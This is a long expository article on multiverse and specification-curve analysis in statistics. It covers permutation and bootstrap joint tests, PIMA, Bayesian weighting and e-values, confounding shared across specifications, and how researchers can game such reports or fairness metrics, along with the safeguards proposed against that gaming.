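| Person | Napped | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Q | Yes | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| R | Yes | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| S | No | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| T | No | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| U | No | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference between group averages | | 2.33 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

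The median estimate is 2.33. There are 20 ways to pick three people out of six, all equally likely. If naps make no difference, everyone would have had the same scores whoever napped, so the researcher can recalculate the three differences for each of the 20 possible groups. Only one other group gives a median of 2.33 or more. If P, R and S had napped, the differences would have been 3, 1 and 3, with a median of 3. Counting the real group, 2 of the 20 groups reach 2.33, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Reporting only score B would have given a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05, and reporting only score C would have given 7/20 = 0.35.

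Real experiments have far too many possible assignments to list, so analysts use a random sample of them. Simonsohn and colleagues used 500. With a grid of 192 specifications, that requires 96,000 regressions, which a computer can run easily. The test is much harder to run in a many-analyst study, because the organisers would need to rerun every team's code hundreds of times.

Analysts can choose what to record in step 3. The published version of the method uses the median estimate, the share of specifications that are significant (p below 0.05) in the predicted direction, and Stouffer's Z. Z takes precision into account without needing a cutoff. Correlation between the specifications' results is not a problem here, because the shuffled datasets show how large Z gets by chance. The 2015 working paper used the share of estimates with the predicted sign instead of Stouffer's Z. An analyst should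 choose the statistic before seeing the results, since trying all three gives three chances of a p-value below 0.05.

### Hurricanes and résumés

Simonsohn and colleagues applied the test to the hurricane data and to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan on racial discrimination in hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave some applicants distinctively Black names, such as Jamal or Lakisha, and others names such as Greg or Emily. They concluded that applicants with Black names got fewer callbacks and gained less from a better résumé.

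The 90 specifications combine three samples (everyone, men only or women only), 15 measures of résumé quality and two regression models. Résumé quality can be defined in so many ways because the experimenters improved résumés differently for different jobs, for example by adding a foreign language or filling a gap in employment. According to the supplement by Simonsohn and colleagues, three of the measures are the experimenters' "high" or "low" label, the number of improvements, and whether that number was above the median. The other 12 use part of the data to predict which improvements attract callbacks, then score the résumés based on those predictions.

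| Claim | Median estimate | Estimates with the predicted sign | Significant estimates with the predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine names make hurricanes deadlier | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.46) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.85) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.03) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.16) |

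For hurricanes, 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets had at least 37 significant results, so the 37 in the real data are no more than we would expect if there were no effect. The callback finding is clearly incompatible with chance, but its p-value for the share of estimates with the predicted sign is 0.125, even though all 90 estimates agree. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so a p-value of 0.125 means that all 90 estimates also had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets.

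The 90 specifications are also less varied than they look for testing whether names affect callbacks, because how one measures résumé quality has little to do with that claim. Simonsohn and colleagues used the same set for both claims only to keep the example simple.

The evidence that Black applicants gain less from a better résumé is weaker. A binomial test on 13 significant results out of 90 gives a p-value below 0.001, but the joint test gives 0.16. Only the median is significant at the usual threshold. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not test this difference directly. They found a significant benefit of résumé quality for one group of names and no significant benefit for the other, which does not establish a significant difference between the groups. In the two specifications from their paper, the difference is not significant.

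The shuffle relies on *exchangeability*, meaning that any applicant or storm could have received any name. This holds for the résumés, because the experimenters assigned the names at random. It is doubtful for the hurricanes, because storms before 1979 could not have received a man's name. Shuffling names only among storms from the same period would be safer. If the older storms were deadlier, though, the full shuffle would overstate the danger of feminine names, and the test still found no significant effect.

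### Data without random assignment

Shuffling doesn't suit most observational data. In the earlier inflammation example, older people have more inflammation. Shuffling the inflammation column would break its link with age as well as its link with depression, so it would remove more than the effect being tested.

Simonsohn and colleagues therefore use a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the existing data. specr implements it in these steps:

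1. For each specification k, subtract the estimated effect from the outcome: y*ₖ = yₖ − bₖxₖ, where bₖ is the estimate and xₖ is the explanatory variable. Running the specification on y*ₖ now gives an estimate of exactly zero.
2. Draw as many rows as the dataset has, at random and with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. Use the same rows for every specification.
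3. Run every specification on those rows, each with its own adjusted outcome, and record the summary statistic.
4. Repeat many times and compare the real statistic with the results.

For example, if a specification estimates that each unit of x raises the outcome by 0.24, the analyst subtracts 0.24 from a person's outcome for each unit of x they have. Any effect in the new samples is then due to chance. Using the same rows for every specification preserves the correlation between specifications. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* uses this version because, unlike the shuffle, it doesn't require random assignment.

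The bootstrap assumes that the rows are independent, the sample is reasonably large, and the effect can be removed by subtraction. It also doesn't remove confounding. If a specification leaves out age, the bootstrap tests whether the biased coefficient differs from zero, and with enough data the result will be significant.

However, the joint test can correct for some bad models. In the simulation where single Poisson regressions gave false positives more than 40% of the time, Simonsohn and colleagues ran five of them. Each used a different imperfect measure of the same explanatory variable, with a correlation of 0.85 with the true variable. The joint test of all five had a false-positive rate at or just above 5% with each of the three statistics. This works because the test runs the same faulty regressions on the resampled data, where they also produce too many significant results. When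 the simulation included a real effect, the joint test detected it more often than the single regressions did, and Stouffer's Z detected it most often.

Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, dispute that the bootstrap works for such models in general. Poisson regression estimates effects on a logarithmic scale, so the effect has to be subtracted from log(y). When y is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and subtracting any finite number leaves it there. A storm with no deaths therefore still has none in the adjusted data, whatever the supposed effect was. For yes-or-no outcomes, the subtraction changes nothing. Girardi and colleagues report that the bootstrap controlled false positives poorly for these models in simulations that included a confounder. The 5% figure may thus not apply to many observational studies of counts or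 yes-or-no outcomes. specr does not allow the test on logistic regressions for this reason.

Girardi and colleagues also say that the shuffle is valid only if the treatment is uncorrelated with the other predictors, as in a perfectly balanced experiment. That seems too strict, because if a researcher assigned the treatment at random, a shuffle that follows the same procedure is valid even when the groups happen to differ on those predictors.

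Software can introduce further errors. An early development version of specr refitted the specifications on too many rows, which made the results under no effect look less variable than they were and made the p-values too small. The developers removed it and asked users to recalculate. They had hesitated to offer the test because they feared people would apply it to specifications that are not equivalent.

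### What a rejection means

The joint test's null hypothesis is that the effect is zero in every specification. Rejecting it means that the effect is not zero in at least one of them. It doesn't show that the effect exists in most specifications, or in the one the authors reported. If 180 specifications have no effect and 12 have a strong one, the test may well reject the null hypothesis, and those 12 may be the ones that use a poor measure.

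Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, distinguish three questions: whether any specification has an effect, how many do, and which ones. The joint test addresses only the first. The m-value, not the joint test, measures how unusual the reported result is among the alternatives.

### Claims about individual specifications

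Researchers usually want to know which specifications they can rely on. Picking the significant ones from the plot would be p-hacking, even though the plot shows every result. The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 192 specifications each would need a p-value below 0.05/192 ≈ 0.00026. As Girardi and colleagues point out, this protects against false positives but makes real effects very hard to detect, because it ignores how similar the specifications are.

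Their alternative, PIMA, is based on flipping signs. Within one specification, the analyst uses the control variables to predict both the explanatory variable and the outcome, and keeps the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. Each person's contribution to the evidence is the product of their two residuals. If people with unexpectedly high inflammation also tend to be unexpectedly depressed, most contributions will be positive. If there is no effect, positive and negative contributions should roughly cancel out.

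Suppose five people contribute 3, 2, −1, 2 and 1, which add up to 7. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these numbers. Six of them give a total of at least 7 or at most −7, so the p-value is 6/32 ≈ 0.19. Real datasets have too many combinations to check them all, so the analyst flips signs at random many times.

PIMA applies the same flips to each person in every specification, which preserves the correlation between the results. After each round, the analyst puts the totals on a common scale and records the largest one, ignoring sign. In the simplest version, the *adjusted p-value* of a specification is the share of rounds in which this largest total is at least as big as the specification's real total. The adjustment raises p-values only slightly when the specifications are nearly identical, because the largest total is then barely larger than the others, and it raises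 them more when the specifications differ a lot.

These adjusted p-values keep the probability of making any false claim at about 5% across the whole set, whichever specifications have a real effect. Researchers can therefore look at all the results, choose a favourite and still report a valid p-value for it. PIMA can also give a lower bound on the share of specifications with an effect, such as "at least 40%", without identifying which ones. This is sometimes possible even when no single specification has a significant adjusted p-value.

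The guarantee holds only if the researchers fixed the set of models before running the analysis and every model in it is reasonable. PIMA still works if the assumed variance is wrong, but not if the model of the average outcome is wrong, so a missing confounder still produces a wrong answer that appears well supported. PIMA also assumes independent observations. Vesely and Andreella extended it to grouped data, such as repeated measurements of the same people, by summarising each group and then flipping the signs of whole groups.

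### Giving better-fitting specifications more weight

Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being*, object to relying on the median estimate, as many joint tests do. They simulated 1,000 observations of a treatment with no effect and a control variable related to both the treatment and the outcome. The estimate is near 0 with the control and near 1 without it. The median of the two is 0.5, and the joint test rejected the null hypothesis in all 100 simulated datasets. The bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

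The test's result was correct, since one of the two specifications has a nonzero coefficient, but it doesn't show whether the treatment works. The specification without the control would fail the condition of statistical validity, so the simulation is better seen as a warning about carelessly chosen sets of specifications than as evidence of a flaw in the arithmetic. Semken and Rossell are still right that the problem matters, because many published sets treat controls as optional.

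Semken and Rossell also object that a median can hide effects that cancel out. In data on British teenagers, they compared those who used social media for at least seven hours a day with those who didn't use it. The heavy users had 2.72 times the odds of depressive symptoms when the teenagers reported on themselves, but 0.49 times the odds of serious difficulties overall when their parents reported on them. A summary across both would make it seem that social media hardly matters. These are associations, and Semken and Rossell do not claim that social media caused either difference.

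Their alternative, *Bayesian specification curve analysis*, keeps each combination of treatment and outcome separate and weights the specifications within it by how well they fit the data. The weight of specification s is approximately proportional to

exp(−EBICₛ / 2)

where EBIC, the extended Bayesian information criterion, is a score that is lower for models that fit well and higher for models with many variables. If the specification with the control scores 10 points lower than the one without it, its weight is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as large. The weighted average of 0 and 1 is then about 0.007 instead of 0.5. In the simulation with a single ineffective treatment, this method produced no false positives.

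However, a model that fits well can still estimate a causal effect wrongly. In the inflammation example, controlling for fatigue improves the prediction of depression because depression causes fatigue. With enough data, the method would give almost all the weight to the specification whose estimate has the wrong sign. Semken and Rossell say that theory must guide the choice of controls. The scores also compare only models of the same outcome in the same observations, so researchers cannot use them to decide whether to drop outliers or which questionnaire to use.

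In a later paper, *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026) concede that the Bayesian version can wrongly drop a necessary control in a finite sample, so it doesn't control false positives exactly. Instead, after excluding colliders and mediators, they keep all the controls and measure the evidence with *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, so the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is then at most 1/20, or 5%.

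Unlike p-values, e-values can be averaged however strongly the tests depend on one another. When there is no effect, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too. If four specifications have e-values of 60, 30, 6 and 4, their average is 25, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that none of them has an effect. E-values from independent datasets can also be multiplied. But e-values often miss real effects unless the sample or the effect is large. In simulations by Rognon-Vael and Rossell, e-values were slightly worse at detecting individual effects than a standard correction of p-values, except when the number of tests was large.

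## What a robust or fragile distribution says about the truth

A significant joint test makes chance an unlikely explanation for a set of results, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. Concluding that a claim is probably true because it holds in most specifications requires several assumptions. Every specification has to estimate the quantity the claim is about. The specifications also have to make different mistakes, because agreement is weak evidence if one mistake could have produced all of it. And a result has to become more likely to be right as more specifications produce it, which is doubtful when an analyst can raise the count by splitting one option into two.

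The premise about different mistakes is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose ten teams each collect their own data, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly finding an effect. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. Now suppose one team runs ten specifications on one dataset, which has a 30% chance of containing a flaw that misleads all of them. The chance that all ten are wrong is still 30%, so running the other nine specifications does not reduce the risk from that flaw.

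### A bias that every specification shares

Imagine that gardening has no effect on mood, but that healthy people garden more and are also in a better mood. With invented numbers, and a variance of 1 for health and for each noise term:

- gardening = 0.5 × health + noise
- mood = 0.5 × health + noise

Health is an unmeasured confounder. The covariance of gardening and mood is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance of gardening is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25. A regression of mood on gardening will give about 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, although the true effect is zero. In a survey of 2,000 people, the standard error is about 0.022, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.24.

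An agent could build a grid of 192 specifications from outlier cutoffs, age bands, regional controls and ways of handling missing answers. If none of these involves health, nearly all the estimates will be close to 0.20 and highly significant. The share supported will be about 100%, and the joint test will reject. More data makes this worse, because with 200,000 people the interval narrows to about 0.196–0.204 around the wrong value. Even controlling for a survey question about health may not help much. If the answers contain as much noise as real variation, the estimate only falls to 0.11, which is still about five standard errors from zero in the survey of 2,000.

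Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, found the same problem in a simulation with ten candidate controls and 1,024 specifications per dataset. Among specifications with the right controls, about 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. When Okubo added an unmeasured confounder, the estimates shifted by 0.20 and practically none of the intervals contained the true effect, but the usual diagnostics did not detect the bias. Okubo recommends adding a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away.

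Estimates can also have the same sign but differ widely in size. In another of Okubo's simulations, the true effect was 0.5. Across all 32 combinations of five controls, every estimate was positive and 98.7% were significant. But two of the controls had a disputed causal role, so there were four possible causal accounts. The estimates from the specifications valid under each account averaged 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09, and only the account that gave 0.50 was correct. A reader could safely have inferred the effect's sign but not its size.

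### How a true effect can look fragile

Now take a claim that is true. Suppose the best analysis has an expected z-statistic of 2.8, which gives it an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05. An analyst also includes an inferior option at each of three choices:

- A short questionnaire correlates 0.7 with the full one, which multiplies the expected z by 0.7.
- A strict exclusion rule halves the sample, which divides it by √2.
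- A control for a mediator removes half of the effect, which halves it.

| Specification | Expected z | Chance of supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Best analysis | 2.80 | 80% |
| Short questionnaire | 1.96 | 50% |
| Half the sample | 1.98 | 51% |
| Mediator controlled | 1.40 | 29% |
| Short questionnaire, half the sample | 1.39 | 28% |
| Short questionnaire, mediator controlled | 0.98 | 16% |
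| Half the sample, mediator controlled | 0.99 | 17% |
| All three changes | 0.69 | 10% |

Averaged over many datasets, 35% of these specifications would support the claim, compared with nearly 100% for the false claim about gardening.

Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that large sets of this kind can become "black holes" that hide true effects. In their simulation of inflammation and depression, the median estimate was close to zero despite a real effect, and about 99% of the specifications used options that they would have excluded on principle. Some controlled for the other biomarkers while testing one, which removes much of the inflammation that the biomarker is supposed to measure. They also cite a published set of 9,216 meta-analyses comparing two drugs. Each covered from five to 42 studies, depending on the inclusion rules, so the estimates must have differed greatly in precision. Gao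 and Xiao therefore interpret a low share of supporting specifications as a sign that a claim depends on its analysis choices, not as proof that it is false.

Okubo's reanalysis of union pay shows both problems in real data. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to control for occupation when estimating how much unions raise wages. Occupation is a confounder if it affects who gets a union job, but a mediator if having a union job affects which occupation someone ends up in. Okubo set out six causal accounts that differ on this and related points, and ran 768 specifications on each of two American samples. An estimate of 0.10 means roughly 10% higher pay.

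| | Household heads, 1982 | Workers, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 595 | 534 |
| Mean of all 768 estimates | 0.076 | 0.246 |
| Positive estimates | 78% | 100% |
| Significant estimates | 75% | 100% |
| Average estimate under each of the six accounts | 0.066 to 0.106 | 0.196 to 0.215 |

Every 1982 specification that is valid under at least one of the six accounts gives a positive and significant estimate. The 1982 result looks fragile because of specifications that are valid under none of them, such as those that control for the type of job but leave out schooling. About 96% of the specifications behind the seemingly perfect 1985 result are also valid under none of the accounts, and the mean estimate across all the 1985 specifications is higher than the mean under any single account.

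The valid specifications for 1982 could still share a bias. Cornwell and Rupert (1988) followed the same household heads over seven years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between workers, and estimated a union effect of only 0.014, which was not significant. Okubo cautions against comparing the two analyses directly, because the older one also controlled for changes in occupation and industry, which may be part of how unions raise pay.

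An experiment can provide an outside check on a multiverse. For one American job-training programme, an experiment estimated the effect on yearly earnings at $1,794, with a 95% confidence interval from $554 to $3,035. Okubo instead compared the trainees with people from a general survey, using all 256 combinations of eight controls. The average estimate was −$1,153, and about half were positive. Specifications that controlled for demographics and for earnings before the training averaged about $1,000, and all of them fell inside the experiment's interval.

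Sometimes a fragile result is simply weak. When Okubo sorted the hurricane-name specifications by causal account, the effect was weak under all four.

### Critique, persuasion and inference

How much these problems matter depends on the purpose of the analysis. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse: reflection and critique, persuasion, and inference.

When a multiverse analysis is used to critique a result, the alternatives only have to be analyses that researchers might plausibly have run, even if they differ in quality or estimand. The critique is unconvincing if nobody in the field would have tried them. The critique also cannot show that the effect is absent, although readers may take it that way.

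An author who wants to persuade uses a multiverse to answer objections before anyone raises them. *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*, written by Rohrer for the Association for Psychological Science, describes how Rohrer and two colleagues did this in 2017 for birth order and personality. Earlier studies had reported effects only in men, only in small families or only in anxious people, and often contradicted one another. The team used a German household survey and varied choices such as family size, the permitted age gap between siblings and whether to control for age, which gave at least 720 models for each outcome.

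For "positive reciprocity", the tendency to return favours, about 10% of the models were significant, and the estimates went in both directions. When the team shuffled birth order, 77 of 500 shuffled datasets had at least as many significant results as the real data, for a p-value of 0.154. Rohrer notes that either direction would have been easy to explain. Firstborns might return favours more because they identify with parents who enforce the rules, or laterborns might do so because they need allies against bigger siblings. The team found similarly little evidence of birth-order effects on other traits, including risk taking, patience and political orientation.

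This argument can persuade even readers who don't assume that the majority is right, because they get much the same answer from whichever analysis they prefer. It works only if the results are nearly unanimous and the set includes the analyses that sceptics would have chosen, which is why Orben and Przybylski's multiverse on screen time failed to convince Twenge. Dilution is also a problem when a multiverse finds no effect. Some of the birth-order models used only families of a particular size, and smaller samples can miss small effects, so the results are probably better evidence against large effects of birth order than against any effect at all.

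Inference is the most demanding use, because researchers want to get the answer from the multiverse when they don't know how to analyse the data. Every specification must then be justified and target the same estimand, and researchers struggle to agree on which ones qualify. Okubo recounts that when Katrin Auspurg applied explicit rules to one of Ganslmeier and Vlandas's political-science applications, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that what counts as justified "is itself heavily contested". Rohrer and colleagues suspect that researchers like the method partly because it spares them from stating causal assumptions, although they cannot choose control variables sensibly without making some.

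Rohrer and colleagues compare the multiverse to the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n). In a real survey, the formula understates the uncertainty because it ignores problems such as nonresponse and wrong answers, but it is still a useful baseline if readers remember what it leaves out. The spread of a multiverse needs similar care because it can be too narrow, as in the gardening example, or too wide if the set includes poor specifications.

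### Should every paper come with a multiverse?

In a February 2026 blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman considers what would happen if automated multiverse analysis became the default. Anyone can already give a paper to an agent and ask it to replicate the analysis, and asking it to vary the decisions as well is a small step. Hullman asks whether this would make peer review more informative or filter out innovative research in favour of safe, incremental results. The danger is that reviewers would end up testing "whether results align with questionable heuristics at scale".

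An agent that treated every available variable as an optional control would repeat the same error across many sound studies of total effects, making them look fragile. A study that introduced a better measure could also look fragile, because the agent would add specifications with the older, noisier measures. Hullman sees no reason why experts should find it easier to agree on a whole multiverse than on a single analysis.

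The case for routine disclosure is that a single published result doesn't show the alternatives, even if the authors preregistered it or, as Short and colleagues add, used a stricter significance threshold. Rohrer and colleagues note that a multiverse also doesn't require anyone to reconstruct which analyses the authors tried. If authors ran the agents on their own papers, they would start from the original data, which would avoid the main weakness of the finance study. Hullman also thinks being open about uncertainty is better than ignoring it.

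Gao and Xiao favour disclosure but warn that if referees expect every result to survive every check, authors may report only the checks their results pass. They consider this concern consistent with how often papers fail to mention their riskiest choices, though that is weak evidence. They recommend reporting how a result holds up across the defensible specifications and being realistic about how often a sound result should hold.

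Much of the disagreement is therefore about what reviewers would do with the results. A journal could require authors to publish the options, the reasons for them and all the estimates without setting a minimum share of specifications that must support the claim. If it required at least half to support the claim, it would accept the false claim about gardening and often reject the true claim in the table of eight specifications. Without a threshold, reviewers would still face Hullman's problem of interpretation, because they would have to judge whether the agent had chosen sensible options.

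### Deflating the multiverse

Researchers can also use a multiverse to decide what to improve before the next study. They can *deflate* it by sharpening the theory or the measurements until fewer options remain defensible. To do this, they find the choices that change the results most, ask why each has more than one defensible option, and work out what evidence would rule some of those options out.

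In the fertility studies, a clearer question about relationships would have cut the 120 specifications in Study 1 to 40. If researchers also had good grounds for using one set of fertile days instead of five, only eight would remain. Rohrer and colleagues suggest measuring fertility on a continuous scale and perhaps asking the women later when their next period began, then counting back from that date to estimate ovulation more precisely. For fields where researchers score the same test differently, Rohrer recommends agreeing on a standard version.

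The reasons for dropping an option have to come from outside the results, such as from a study of how accurate a measure is. Otherwise analysts could use deflation to remove inconvenient specifications. Deflation also doesn't remove a shared bias, since eight specifications can all be wrong for the same reason just as easily as 120 can.

Deflating a multiverse may require new data. In the 1982 union sample, the estimated effect on pay is about 11% if occupation is a confounder and about 7% if it is a mediator. Running more specifications cannot settle which estimate is right. Okubo also describes a seventh account, in which people's earlier occupation affects whether they get a union job, which then affects their later occupation. Under that account, no set of controls from a one-off survey gives the right answer. A survey that recorded people's occupations before they took union jobs would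 supply the missing measurement, but analysts would still have to assume that no other unmeasured factor affected both union status and pay.

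## Gaming the report by choosing the claim and the set

An analyst corrupts a deflated multiverse by dropping an option because of its result, or by letting results guide any other decision about what enters the set. A team can often get the answer it wants from a multiverse without making up any numbers. Nobody seems to have documented a researcher doing this deliberately. The case that it could happen rests mostly on arithmetic, along with machine learning experiments in which researchers varied how they scored a system to see how much the score changed.

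### Adding and removing options

Suppose a set has three choices with two options each, which makes eight specifications. One choice is the outcome, A or B, and the claim holds in every specification that uses A and in none that uses B, so four of the eight support it. The analyst then adds two near-copies of A, such as the same questionnaire with slightly different rules for missing answers. The outcome now has four options, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 specifications, and 12 of them support the claim.

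| Outcomes in the set | Specifications | Supporting the claim | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| A, two near-copies of A, and B | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| A, B, and two near-copies of B | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| A only | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The data are the same in all four rows. If the set contains *a* versions of outcome A and *b* versions of outcome B, the share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), however many other choices the set contains. The median estimate also moves towards the outcome with more versions.

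The rule against redundant specifications forbids obvious copies. An analyst can apply it without looking at any effect, by checking how strongly two versions of a measure correlate, but must still decide whether a correlation of 0.95 makes them the same measure. Weighting is another remedy. If all the versions of A together get half the weight and all the versions of B get the other half, the share is 50% in each of the first three rows. But the analyst then has to choose the weights too, and giving A a weight of 0.7 produces a share of 70%.

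Reporting the share separately for each outcome is simpler. "100% with A, 0% with B" is correct in the first three rows, and padding doesn't change it. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) also avoids treating frequencies as probabilities, and the simplest summary it uses is the range of the estimates. Near-copies hardly affect the range, but a single extreme option can widen it.

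In the last row of the table, the analyst has left out B. The obvious countermeasure is to publish every excluded option with the reason for excluding it, so that readers can check whether the analyst applied those reasons consistently. If low reliability rules out one questionnaire, it should rule out every equally unreliable questionnaire.

Readers can also work out how much an exclusion could matter. Suppose 60 of 100 specifications support a claim, and the team used only two of the three options for one choice. Adding the third option would add 50 specifications. The share supporting the claim would fall to 40% if none of them supported it and rise to 73% if all of them did.

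A reason for rejecting a method is more convincing if someone can test it. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) makes this argument about methods for combining the results of many studies. These methods can disagree because they make different assumptions about publication bias and how much the true effect varies between studies. Testing the assumptions gives an analyst grounds for rejecting a method other than disliking its result. But such tests can miss problems when there are few studies, and the analyst can decide how strictly to apply them.

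None of this helps with an option the team never lists. Asking many outside researchers for options, as Heyman and colleagues did in *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*, makes it harder to leave out options that other people in the field would think of.

### Burying an unwelcome effect

A critic can make a finding look fragile by adding noisy options, even without near-copies of an option that contradicts it. Suppose an analysis using a full 25-item questionnaire has an 80% chance of finding a true effect significant. With the reliabilities that Del Giudice and Gangestad estimated (0.80 for the full questionnaire and 0.14 for a single item), an analysis using one item has only about a 21% chance. If the critic includes the full questionnaire and each of the 25 items as separate options, the share of analyses expected to support the finding drops from 80% to about 24%. The critic could also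 add shorter versions of the questionnaire, of which there are 300 with two items and 12,650 with four.

This can happen without bad intent, as in a dispute over a 2019 study of women's preferences for muscular men. The study used five supposed cues of upper-body strength, such as the ratio of shoulders to hips. According to Del Giudice and Gangestad, only two of the five independently predicted how physically dominant the men looked to raters. Those two gave larger effects than the others in the multiverse, and combining just the two gave still larger effects. Gangestad was one of the study's critics, so this is one side's account.

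Setting a minimum reliability in advance keeps out the worst measures, but it also gives defenders of a claim a respectable way to exclude measures they dislike, for instance by setting the minimum just above the reliability of an inconvenient one. Another safeguard is to count the specifications that contradict the published estimate, meaning those whose confidence intervals exclude it. Random error in an outcome mostly widens the interval, so an analysis with a noisy outcome will usually neither support nor contradict the claim. Counting contradictions works less well when an explanatory variable is noisy, because the error also pulls the estimate towards zero.

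A diluted set of specifications can look authoritative because it is large. Linde and colleagues put the political-science multiverse of Ganslmeier and Vlandas at 3.6 billion specifications. Auspurg objected that many of the models were unjustified, and this objection would be just as serious if the multiverse had contained only a thousand.

### Varying only the harmless choices

An analyst can also leave the decisive choice out of the grid. In the padding example, suppose the analyst fixes the outcome at A, keeps the other two choices and adds ten more that hardly matter, with two options each. The set then has 2¹² = 4,096 specifications, and all of them support the claim. Each option may be defensible, and the analyst can truthfully say that A is a standard outcome.

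To expose this, a team can publish the choices it fixed as well as those it varied, and then change each fixed choice on its own. This requires few extra specifications. A paper with 26 choices and 215 options, the medians in Gao and Xiao's finance study, would need 215 − 26 = 189 specifications beyond the main one, about as many as the study's median grid contains. The check would catch outcome B. It would miss a claim that fails only when two of the fixed choices change together, and it covers only choices that somebody has noticed.

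### Fairness scores as a test case

Researchers have measured this kind of freedom most directly in machine learning, where companies may want to show that a system treats groups equally. A *fairness metric* is a score for how differently a system treats groups. Meding and Hagendorff describe two ways to misuse such scores in *Fairness Hacking* (2023), which are searching through attributes such as age, sex and race under a single metric and searching through metrics for a single attribute.

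Meding and Hagendorff trained a model to predict how much medical care people would use. For race, 4 of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against Black people, so someone who reported only one metric could argue either side. They also cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for assessing whether defendants are likely to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either organisation of deliberate manipulation.

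They recommend correcting for the number of attributes tested, since someone who checks enough attributes will find an apparent bias by chance. In the medical data, one gap between racial groups was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for all 134 attributes, the interval included zero. The correction guards against false accusations, but a company that wanted to find no discrimination could widen the interval for race by testing dozens of irrelevant attributes. The Bonferroni correction has the same weakness in a multiverse, where extra specifications make the significance threshold stricter for every result.

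*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) also kept the metric fixed. It trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance and scored each one in 28 ways, which combine three choices: whether to merge the smaller racial groups, whether to leave some groups out of the evaluation, and which of seven sets of people to evaluate. The score, the *equalized odds difference*, is the largest gap between groups in either the true-positive or the false-positive rate, so 0 means equal treatment and 1 is the worst possible result.

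Merging groups can hide a gap. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of insured people in the majority group, 60% in one minority and 100% in another of the same size. The largest gap is 40 percentage points. If the analyst merges the two minorities, their combined rate is 80% and the gap disappears.

Simson and colleagues found that, for 94.5% of the models, changing the evaluation could move the score by at least 0.9. They examined two models in detail, which scored 1.000 and 0.638 under the standard evaluation. Other evaluations of the same predictions could give both models a perfect score of 0.

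These figures probably overstate what a careful manipulator could get away with. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage some of the options they included, such as leaving out whole racial groups. The smallest groups also have very few people, so a handful of predictions can push a group's rate to 0% or 100%. Still, the experiment shows that three evaluation choices alone can move a score across almost its entire range. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the scores from every evaluation, and suggest that people with a stake in the system could request them. They concede that their list of choices is incomplete, so whoever draws up the list can still shape the result.

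### Changing the set after seeing the results

Analysts often have good reasons to revise a multiverse after running it, such as finding a bug or a model that fits badly. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes the work as iterative, and its software estimates the results early so that analysts can stop a run, refine the set and continue. The same feature lets an analyst see which options weaken the claim and then look for reasons to drop them. Five options that an analyst could plausibly include or leave out allow 2⁵ = 32 sets. Picking one of them after seeing the results brings back the garden of forking paths, and the joint test no longer has a 5% false-positive rate.

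Preregistration addresses this kind of gaming. Simonsohn and colleagues proposed in 2015 that researchers register the whole specification curve instead of a single specification. Listing every defensible specification in advance is laborious, and *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool (SMART) for Defining Multiverse Analyses* presents software for the task.

Researchers can add to a registered set of specifications after seeing the data. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) studies a scheme in which they register some specifications first and announce others later, keeping the two groups separate. Even an ideally rational researcher may want to depart from a plan that allows only a limited set of specifications.

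Registration is much weaker when the data already exist. A researcher can have an agent run the full set on a public dataset in an afternoon, then register the version that looks best. The date on the plan doesn't show whether the researcher had already seen the results. To rule this out, the data holder would have to release the data only after registration.

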